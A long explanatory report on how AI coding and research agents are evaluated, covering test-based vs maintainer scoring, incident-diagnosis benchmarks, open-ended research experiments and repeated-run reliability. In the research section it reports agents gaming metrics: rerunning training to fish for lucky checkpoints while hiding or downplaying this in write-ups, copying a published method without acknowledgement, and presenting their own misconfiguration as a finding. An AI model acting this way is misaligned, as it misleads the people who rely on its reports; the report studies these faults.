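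The problem persists in newer models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified. For each passing repair, they had another model search for an input on which the repair behaved differently from the developer's fix. It found one for nearly a third of the passing repairs, and excluding those repairs lowered the score to 58.2%.

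But a repair that behaves differently from the developer's is not necessarily wrong. PatchDiff, an earlier audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, compared 877 passing repairs with the developers' fixes in a similar way and flagged 260. Reviewers examined 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Bug reports often don't specify what the software should do with an unusual input, and the developer's choice may have been accidental. Opus 4.8's true rate of correct repairs is therefore probably between 58% and 85%.

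Adding tests can also bring back the problem of rejecting good work. Wu and colleagues note that the *SWE-ABS* team checked all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 where its new tests depended on quirks of the developer's fix. The team revised or removed them, but its final count still depends on how well it did so.

Ma and colleagues also tested what information Opus 4.8 was missing. Telling it which files and functions to change raised its score on the hidden tests only from 85.0% to 88.2%. Giving it a correct formal specification (a precise mathematical statement of what the repaired code must do) raised the score to about 95%. The score didn't improve when Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications, which were usually right about the functions they covered but left out part of the behavior the repair required.

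This suggests that the agent's main difficulty was working out what the repair had to do. However, Ma and colleagues built the specifications with the developer's fix and the hidden tests in view, so the specifications may supply details that the bug report should have contained. Some of the 10-point gain is therefore probably due to incomplete bug reports rather than the agent's failure to understand them.

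### Whether a maintainer would accept the repair

METR has twice compared automatic scoring with the standard of a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept.

For the earlier comparison, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review is weak evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a passing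 submission up to standard. The original work took 1.3 hours on average, so a passing submission might save time even if it needs fixing.

The follow-up by METR (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, and METR used that figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. For example, if they accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR scored the model at 50%, because 34% is half of 68%.

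After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Reviewers rejected repairs for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code, and some passing repairs didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the maintainers' standard, but on many tasks where Sonnet's repair failed the tests, Opus 4's failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models of its time.

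The difference is even larger when expressed as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success was judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. Experts disagree, too. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, professional developers gave five independent judgments on each of 189 repairs, and all five agreed on only 62%.

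METR also found little sign of tests rejecting good work. When maintainers looked at repairs that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected repair for only one of 27 bug reports. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two samples differ. METR used a small, unsystematic sample from three projects, and several of its models were fairly weak and had usually failed for good reasons. As models improve, they solve the fair tasks, so a growing share of their remaining failures comes from unfair ones.

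METR hasn't published a maintainer review of the models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a set of 100 tasks from 12 open-source repositories that includes bugs an agent can investigate only by running the software. It reports one score for passing tests of the software's behavior and a stricter one that also depends on code quality. The stricter score penalizes, for example, needlessly long code and departures from a project's usual practices (Snorkel AI, 2026). The table combines the current leaderboard with the July scores from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). The last column divides the stricter score by the basic one.

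| Model | Passes the tests | Also meets the quality standard | Share of passing work that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (July) | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

In July, GPT-5.5 had the highest test score of the models in the table and the lowest quality score, so choosing a model by its test results alone would have been a mistake. OpenAI's newer model has closed most of that gap. The Claude models have improved almost entirely by passing more tests, while the share of their passing work that meets the standard has barely changed. More than a third of the passing work by the best models still doesn't meet the standard. Snorkel's quality judgments are only a stand-in for those of a project's own maintainers.

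### Finding the cause of an incident

When a running system fails, engineers usually start with alerts and telemetry rather than a clear bug report. Telemetry is the data that a system records about itself, including logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use over time) and traces (records of a single request's path through several services). Diagnosis benchmarks test whether agents can find the root cause from this material.

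OpenRCA uses telemetry recorded during 335 failures in real companies' systems. The agent can write code to search the data but has no access to the system itself. Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's original ITBench run a live demonstration application, plant a fault in it, and simulate users so that symptoms appear. The agent can then run commands as an engineer would, and in some tasks it must also repair the system. The stated cause is less certain for recorded failures than for planted ones, because it depends on what the company's engineers concluded at the time.

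ITBench-AA, a 2026 version by IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 59 incidents that people wrote based on real events. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, each one includes alerts, traces, metrics and files that describe the applications involved. In one incident, seven alerts report high error rates, and the correct diagnosis is that someone took servers offline for maintenance. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for the incident. Otherwise, its score is the share of its proposed causes that are correct, so wrong guesses lower it.

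Agents have improved a great deal at this kind of work. When OpenRCA appeared in 2025, the best model solved about 11% of its cases. On ITBench-AA, *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports top scores of 46.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 45.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference between them is not statistically significant, because a score near 50% on 59 incidents has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

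A later model did much better on a different test, the category of APEX-SWE that covers diagnosing and debugging failures. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), from the company Mercor, which makes the test, reports that Fable 5 scored 69.7% in that category in June, 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8. No earlier model had reached 50%. Mercor attributes the gain partly to Fable 5 searching code, running tests and querying logs at the same time, while Opus 4.8 read one file after another and followed one hypothesis at a time.

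A larger set of incidents makes it easier to tell models apart. ORCA-bench has 755, enough to cut the margin of error to about 3.6 points. Polylane's *AI SRE benchmark*, published on December 1, 2026, uses ORCA-bench to rank current models by accuracy and cost per task (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping systems running). But Polylane sells a product that investigates incidents and included it in the ranking. Polylane had an interest in the result and could have tuned its product to these incidents, so someone independent needs to repeat the comparison.

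### One incident, several scores

The scoring rule matters as much as the incidents. Suppose an online shop has a pricing service that keeps recent prices in a cache, a fast temporary store. At 14:02 an engineer enters the wrong address for the cache in the configuration. On every request, the service now waits two seconds for the cache before reading the price from its database instead.

The checkout, search and recommendation services each wait only one second for prices from the pricing service, and all three start to report timeouts. The pricing service reports no errors because it still answers every request, though slowly. Its database is much busier than usual because the cache no longer handles most of the load.

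The benchmark's ground truth records the faulty service (pricing), the cause (a wrong cache address), and the time (14:02). One agent looks at the most prominent alert and blames a slow network at checkout, where only a symptom appeared. Another follows the traces to the pricing service, sees the busy database, and concludes that the service has too much traffic. A third compares the configuration before and after 14:02 and finds the wrong address. All three get the time right because the alerts show it.

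| Answer | Only the service counts | All three fields must match | One-third for each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network at checkout | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Too much traffic at the pricing service | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Wrong cache address at the pricing service | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always found the right service but gave the wrong reason would score 100%, 0% or 67%, depending on the scoring rule. OpenRCA's questions ask for different fields, so a correct answer to one may show much less understanding than a correct answer to another. Under ITBench-AA's rule, the first two answers would score zero if a cause has to include the reason. An agent that correctly identified the wrong cache address as a cause but also listed two false causes would score one-third.

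Partial credit is sometimes reasonable, because an engineer who learns that the fault is in the pricing service has three fewer places to search. But if the engineer also believes the explanation about traffic, they will probably add more servers, which would all use the same wrong address, and the timeouts would continue. The partial score may be a fair measure of usefulness for an agent that only advises a person, but the strict score is more relevant for one that acts on its own diagnosis.

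The root cause is also debatable. The wrong address set off the failure, but the shop might have noticed nothing if the pricing service had waited only a tenth of a second for its cache. A reviewer might reasonably blame the timeout setting, or the lack of any check on configuration changes. The benchmark accepts only the cause its builders wrote down. They can reduce the ambiguity by giving the agent a fixed list of possible causes, but the list is a hint it wouldn't have in a real incident.

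Other features of these benchmarks probably make diagnosis look easier than it is. The planted fault is usually the only problem in an otherwise quiet system, so an agent can often succeed by finding whatever changed just before the alerts. In a busy company, engineers might have made 30 changes in the same hour, and two faults may be active at once. A model has also very likely seen the code of the public demonstration applications that AIOpsLab runs and learned how their services depend on each other, which it would not know about a company's private system.

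Missing telemetry has the opposite effect. Suppose the pricing service doesn't log failed connections to its cache, and the benchmark's data leave out the history of configuration changes. The agent then can't tell whether the cache address is wrong or the cache has crashed. With a live system it could try to connect to the cache, but with recorded data it can only guess. The most accurate answer would be that the pricing service became slow at 14:02 and the data don't show why, but that answer would score zero if all three fields had to match.

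## Experiments on research tasks

Some research experiments give the agent a number to improve or a published result to reproduce. Others give it an open question and have experts read what it writes. Agents now match or beat skilled people at improving a number, but experts have found serious faults in their open-ended work.

### Improving a visible score

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, was an early comparison of AI agents with people. It used seven machine learning problems that METR later included in its time-horizon tasks. Each person or agent got a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and a way to check their score. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of them and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

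The agents used models from 2024. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Wijk and colleagues took the best result from several separate attempts, so 32 hours of human time meant the best of four eight-hour attempts. An agent could divide the same 32 hours into 64 half-hour runs. Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and although most scored close to zero, a few were excellent. On one problem, speeding up a small program that runs on a GPU, both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine experts who tried it.

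Choosing the best of 64 attempts takes no skill when a program scores them all. This helps with work of this kind, but most of the advantage disappears when a person has to read every attempt.

METR's November 2026 results on optimization tasks show that the RE-Bench figures no longer describe current models. Other recent evidence comes from speedruns, contests to train a small model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of agents beating the human baseline in a speedrun based on NanoGPT, a small language model. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of how Mythos 5.2 performed on a restricted version of that speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could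 fully automate AI research.

The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 saved most of their time by changing an existing setting, the length of training, which they cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas. Each solution was run 200 times so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result. The "specification gaming" in the title is another name for reward hacking.

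AutoLab, a 2026 benchmark, has 36 open-ended tasks in system optimization, model development, GPU programming and puzzles, each with a wall-clock time limit. According to Jules's article *AutoLab*, on an AI-written blog, the best predictor of success was how persistently an agent measured its work, edited it and tried again. The quality of its first attempt mattered less. Many models stopped too early or used up their tokens without making progress. Claude Opus 4.6 led in all four areas in June, but several stronger models have come out since.

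Kirgis and colleagues cite PostTrainBench as another case of an agent stopping early. In this benchmark, agents must improve small language models within a fixed time. The evaluators had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time was up. Some of an agent's apparent persistence can therefore come from the scaffold or the evaluators.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) is a pilot study of people working with models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

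Without random assignment, better researchers might choose the newer model and make it look more useful than it is. Giving everyone the same task also prevents people from taking on different work because they have a better model. The 1.8-fold speedup compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI, or what either could do alone. The pilot covers only one task, with a clear measure of success. If such optimization took up a fifth of a researcher's week, doing it 1.8 times as fast would save about 9% of the week.

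### Replicating and rediscovering published work

Replication is closer to ordinary research because the agent has to build a whole experiment, but evaluators can still check its work against the published result. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. A language model graded the work against detailed checklists that the papers' authors helped write. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

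Kirgis and colleagues cite 2026 work in which current models reproduced published research far better than models could two years earlier. Inherent, a startup, says its agent beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating papers. According to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI 'teammate' just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the agent runs on a fairly small model that the company trained to choose worthwhile experiments. If an independent test confirms the company's claim, it would suggest that developers can train models to have some of the judgment research requires, at least when there is a known result to aim for.

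The task becomes much harder when the agent doesn't have the paper. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find an improvement as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published for training a language model on its own earlier mistakes. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

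On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of clock time and left out gains that the rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%. Even that remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless reported gains. They had rerun almost identical training many times, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will beat the average by nearly two points without any real improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would therefore have to check all of the work before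 using it.

Owen and Bye then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when it had the paper's text. So the agents had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with it. This evidence covers only one technique. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models would have a year ago.

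### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents no target score. They took the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper answering it. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The original researchers wrote the questions without suggesting an approach, and later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

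One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift, which here means that a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike the data it learned from.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 in credits for calling the model, further credits for GPUs, its own computer and full access to the web. Each could check its spending and remaining time at any time, and could send drafts to a reviewing sub-agent and three outside AI reviewing tools.

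Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day limit by a day when the agents submitted papers that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject." They also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked the agents to make the papers easier to read, but gave no advice on either research question.

The original researchers rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
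| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code that reproduces their results. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting. One was that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

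The agents made mistakes in interpreting their results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to the first of its three methods after five hours, having seen some basic positive results. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small tests and artificial shifts in the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, which six failed approaches do not prove. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy."

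A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. The personas agent had used just over a third of its token budget when it finished, and the other agent about 40%. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again.

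They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another study of agents that write whole papers, warns against relying on that tool alone. It likewise concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from the conference. One agent never used its single paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool.

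Kirgis and colleagues checked whether OpenClaw was to blame by giving the distribution-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found and used data with a real shift, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the time had gone on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

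None of the agents appears to have hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper more convincing. Unlike the agents that Owen and Bye tested, they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Perhaps this is because Owen and Bye's agents were trying to raise a metric, while these agents had to satisfy a critical reviewer. That explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used mostly different models.

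The grading was not neutral. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and are coauthors of the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced how the team did the research. But the team recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and it released the expert reviews for others to check.

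### Tasks that depend on judgment

METR's November 2026 update includes smaller tasks that also lack quick feedback, such as the one in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR's researchers would want to use. If the ratings are sound, models have improved considerably in a year.

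In another of METR's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used a similar benchmark, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in the summer. Todd (2026) reports in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that the benchmark contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. No program can establish how good such an argument is, so the result can be no more reliable than the human judgments it is based on.

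Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. Epoch grades each result by hand against a list of requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

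The next round appeared on November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

The faults resemble those in the unpublished-papers experiment. In November, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have looked at the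 empty answers, raised the budget and rerun the experiment.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. They say Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those results if a person had submitted them. But an employee's first draft might also score below 100%, so a fairer comparison would grade employees' first drafts too.

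Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered is sensible for a test of what models still can't do, but it means the test will keep showing failure on all the remaining tasks even as models take over more of the work.

### Missing judgment or too little evidence

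These experiments suggest that agents lack research judgment. When a task has an automatic score, the agent can use it to tell whether an idea has failed or an attempt is worth keeping. Without a score, the agent has to judge this itself. Several teams have independently seen agents draw big conclusions from small or faulty tests and stay with a weak approach for too long.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found something similar in political economy. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. If this holds up elsewhere, models may be weaker at choosing what to study than at planning how to study it.

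Another possibility is that these results show little about agents in general, because only a few people have graded a few pieces of work. Before the unpublished-papers experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a grader would give an agent's paper a weak accept or better. If that were the true chance for each paper, graders would reject both papers 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even with a 75% chance of acceptance, they would reject both one time in 16. Twenty rejections in a row would be much stronger evidence, because with a 30% chance of acceptance that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

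Experts also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. Humans wrote these papers, and the reviewers had no special stake in the questions.

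Even allowing for small samples and differences in taste, current agents seem to make poor decisions in open-ended research, at least in the few settings that people have examined closely. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline. One agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours, and another reported its own configuration error as a discovery.

The cause of the problem is much less clear. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a lack of creativity and judgment, but some of their coauthors attribute it to faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early belief. These explanations call for different remedies. A scaffold that makes an agent repeat each failed test on a larger scale might help if the agent gives up too early, but an agent that can't think of a better experiment would still need better ideas.

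There is even less evidence on how quickly the weakness is disappearing. Todd argues that people confuse being worse at a task with not improving at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. Todd also allows that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast. The best score in Epoch's results rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, which fits this view only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

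The rate matters because the slowest part of research limits how fast the whole can go. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, from computing. If agents did half of the work a hundred times as fast and the other half at the old speed, research would be less than twice as fast overall.

A better experiment could separate the two explanations by giving 20 unpublished questions to agents and to researchers new to them, with the same number of days and the same budget. Several experts would grade each paper without knowing who wrote it. If the human papers did clearly better, small samples and biased graders could no longer explain the agents' failures. If the experts rejected most of the human papers too, the deadline or the grading standard would largely explain them. Unlike RE-Bench, none of the 2026 experiments on open-ended research questions gave people the same task under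 the same limits.

Evaluators could also let a researcher make one decision during an agent's run, such as whether to abandon a hypothesis, and leave the rest to the agent. A large improvement would show that the agent's problem was that decision, while no improvement would point to how it carried out the work. In a simpler test, evaluators could choose an optimization task that agents already do well and hide the score until the end. If this lowered agents' results much more than people's, it would show that agents' success on such tasks depends heavily on having a score to follow.

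## Repeated runs, computing budget and cost

Most of the results so far are average success rates. A 50% average can come from an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks or from one that has an even chance on every task, and only the second can solve more tasks with repeated runs. An average also leaves out how much computation the runs used and what they cost, and either can change which agent is the better choice.

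### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators can tell these two agents apart by running each task several times and reporting pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where tests can pick out one correct program from many attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, later introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for work that has to go right every time. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

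Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both figures from n runs with c successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed, is about 8%. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power would give 17%. That method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate p raises p^5 by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

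The formulas assume that every run starts from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only when earlier runs don't affect later ones. Evaluators can reset a test environment, but an agent that has restarted a live service or edited its database has changed the problem for the next run. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, counts system errors as failed runs. This makes sense for a company that has to pay for the run anyway, but it combines the agent's mistakes with server faults.

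Scores from repeated runs depend heavily on how successes are distributed across tasks. In METR's results, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of solving a task in the last group, pass@6 (the chance that at least one of six runs succeeds) would be 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/64), or about 66%, and pass^6 (the chance that all six succeed) would be 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/64, or about 34%.

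| | GPT-5's pattern | An even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| pass@6 | 66% | 98% |
| pass^6 | 34% | 2% |

Pass@6 is the relevant figure for an engineer who can retry and has a test that recognizes a good repair. With GPT-5's pattern of results, two attempts solve 58% of the tasks and six solve 66%. A third of the tasks stay unsolved however many times the engineer tries.

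For someone who can't retry, perhaps because a failed run would damage customers' data, the relevant measure is pass^6, the chance that six runs at a task all succeed. GPT-5's 34% comes almost entirely from tasks it always solves, and a few trial runs on a test copy can help identify them. After one success, its chance of succeeding on the next run at the same task rises from 50% to 83%. After one failure, it drops to 17%. An agent with an even chance on every task would almost never succeed in all six runs, and its chance on the next run would stay at 50% whatever the first result.

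"Always" here means in every run METR tried. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a perfect record over a few runs doesn't establish a 100% success probability. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would succeed in six out of six runs more than half the time, but it would almost certainly fail at least once in a hundred runs.

### Variation between identical runs

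In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They ran every combination of three openly available models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. With one of the scaffolds, Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had the same chance of solving every task, those last two figures would be 99% and 10%, so Devstral-2, like GPT-5, mostly solved the same tasks each time. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, was less consistent, averaging 34.4% with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

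Scores for the whole benchmark also varied, with the best and worst of ten identical evaluations between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A gain of two or three points may therefore well be luck if developers ran each agent only once. The variation remained even with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, because small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change a token. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

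These models are much weaker than current ones. Multi-hour runs also usually require the scaffold to summarize its history, which neither of these scaffolds did. Long runs could vary more if the summaries drop different details each time.

Consistency across repeated runs also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analyses. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 54.2% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 31.2%. In another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt.

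### Consistency, robustness and calibration

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured several aspects of reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

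Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Each task is run five times, so an even split, which would score 0, can't occur. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2. The tracker lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the lower scores in the first draft of the research are out of date.

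An agent can also score high for consistency by failing consistently. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents.

Most agents did nearly as well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates more, by 4% to 24% relative to the original wording. This matters for debugging because two engineers rarely describe the same failure in the same words.

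A well-calibrated agent succeeds in, for example, about 80% of the runs for which it reports 80% confidence. Recent models are better calibrated. But if an agent reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and a reviewer still can't tell which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent gives a successful run higher confidence than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80% success, scores 0.54, and the best score is 0.75. A company would take a big risk by skipping review whenever an agent reports high confidence.

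Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why this conclusion could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and reliability might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, although they think high-stakes unsupervised work would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. A straight-line projection would also have agents reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect that because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Their tasks are also quite different from multi-hour software work, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best.

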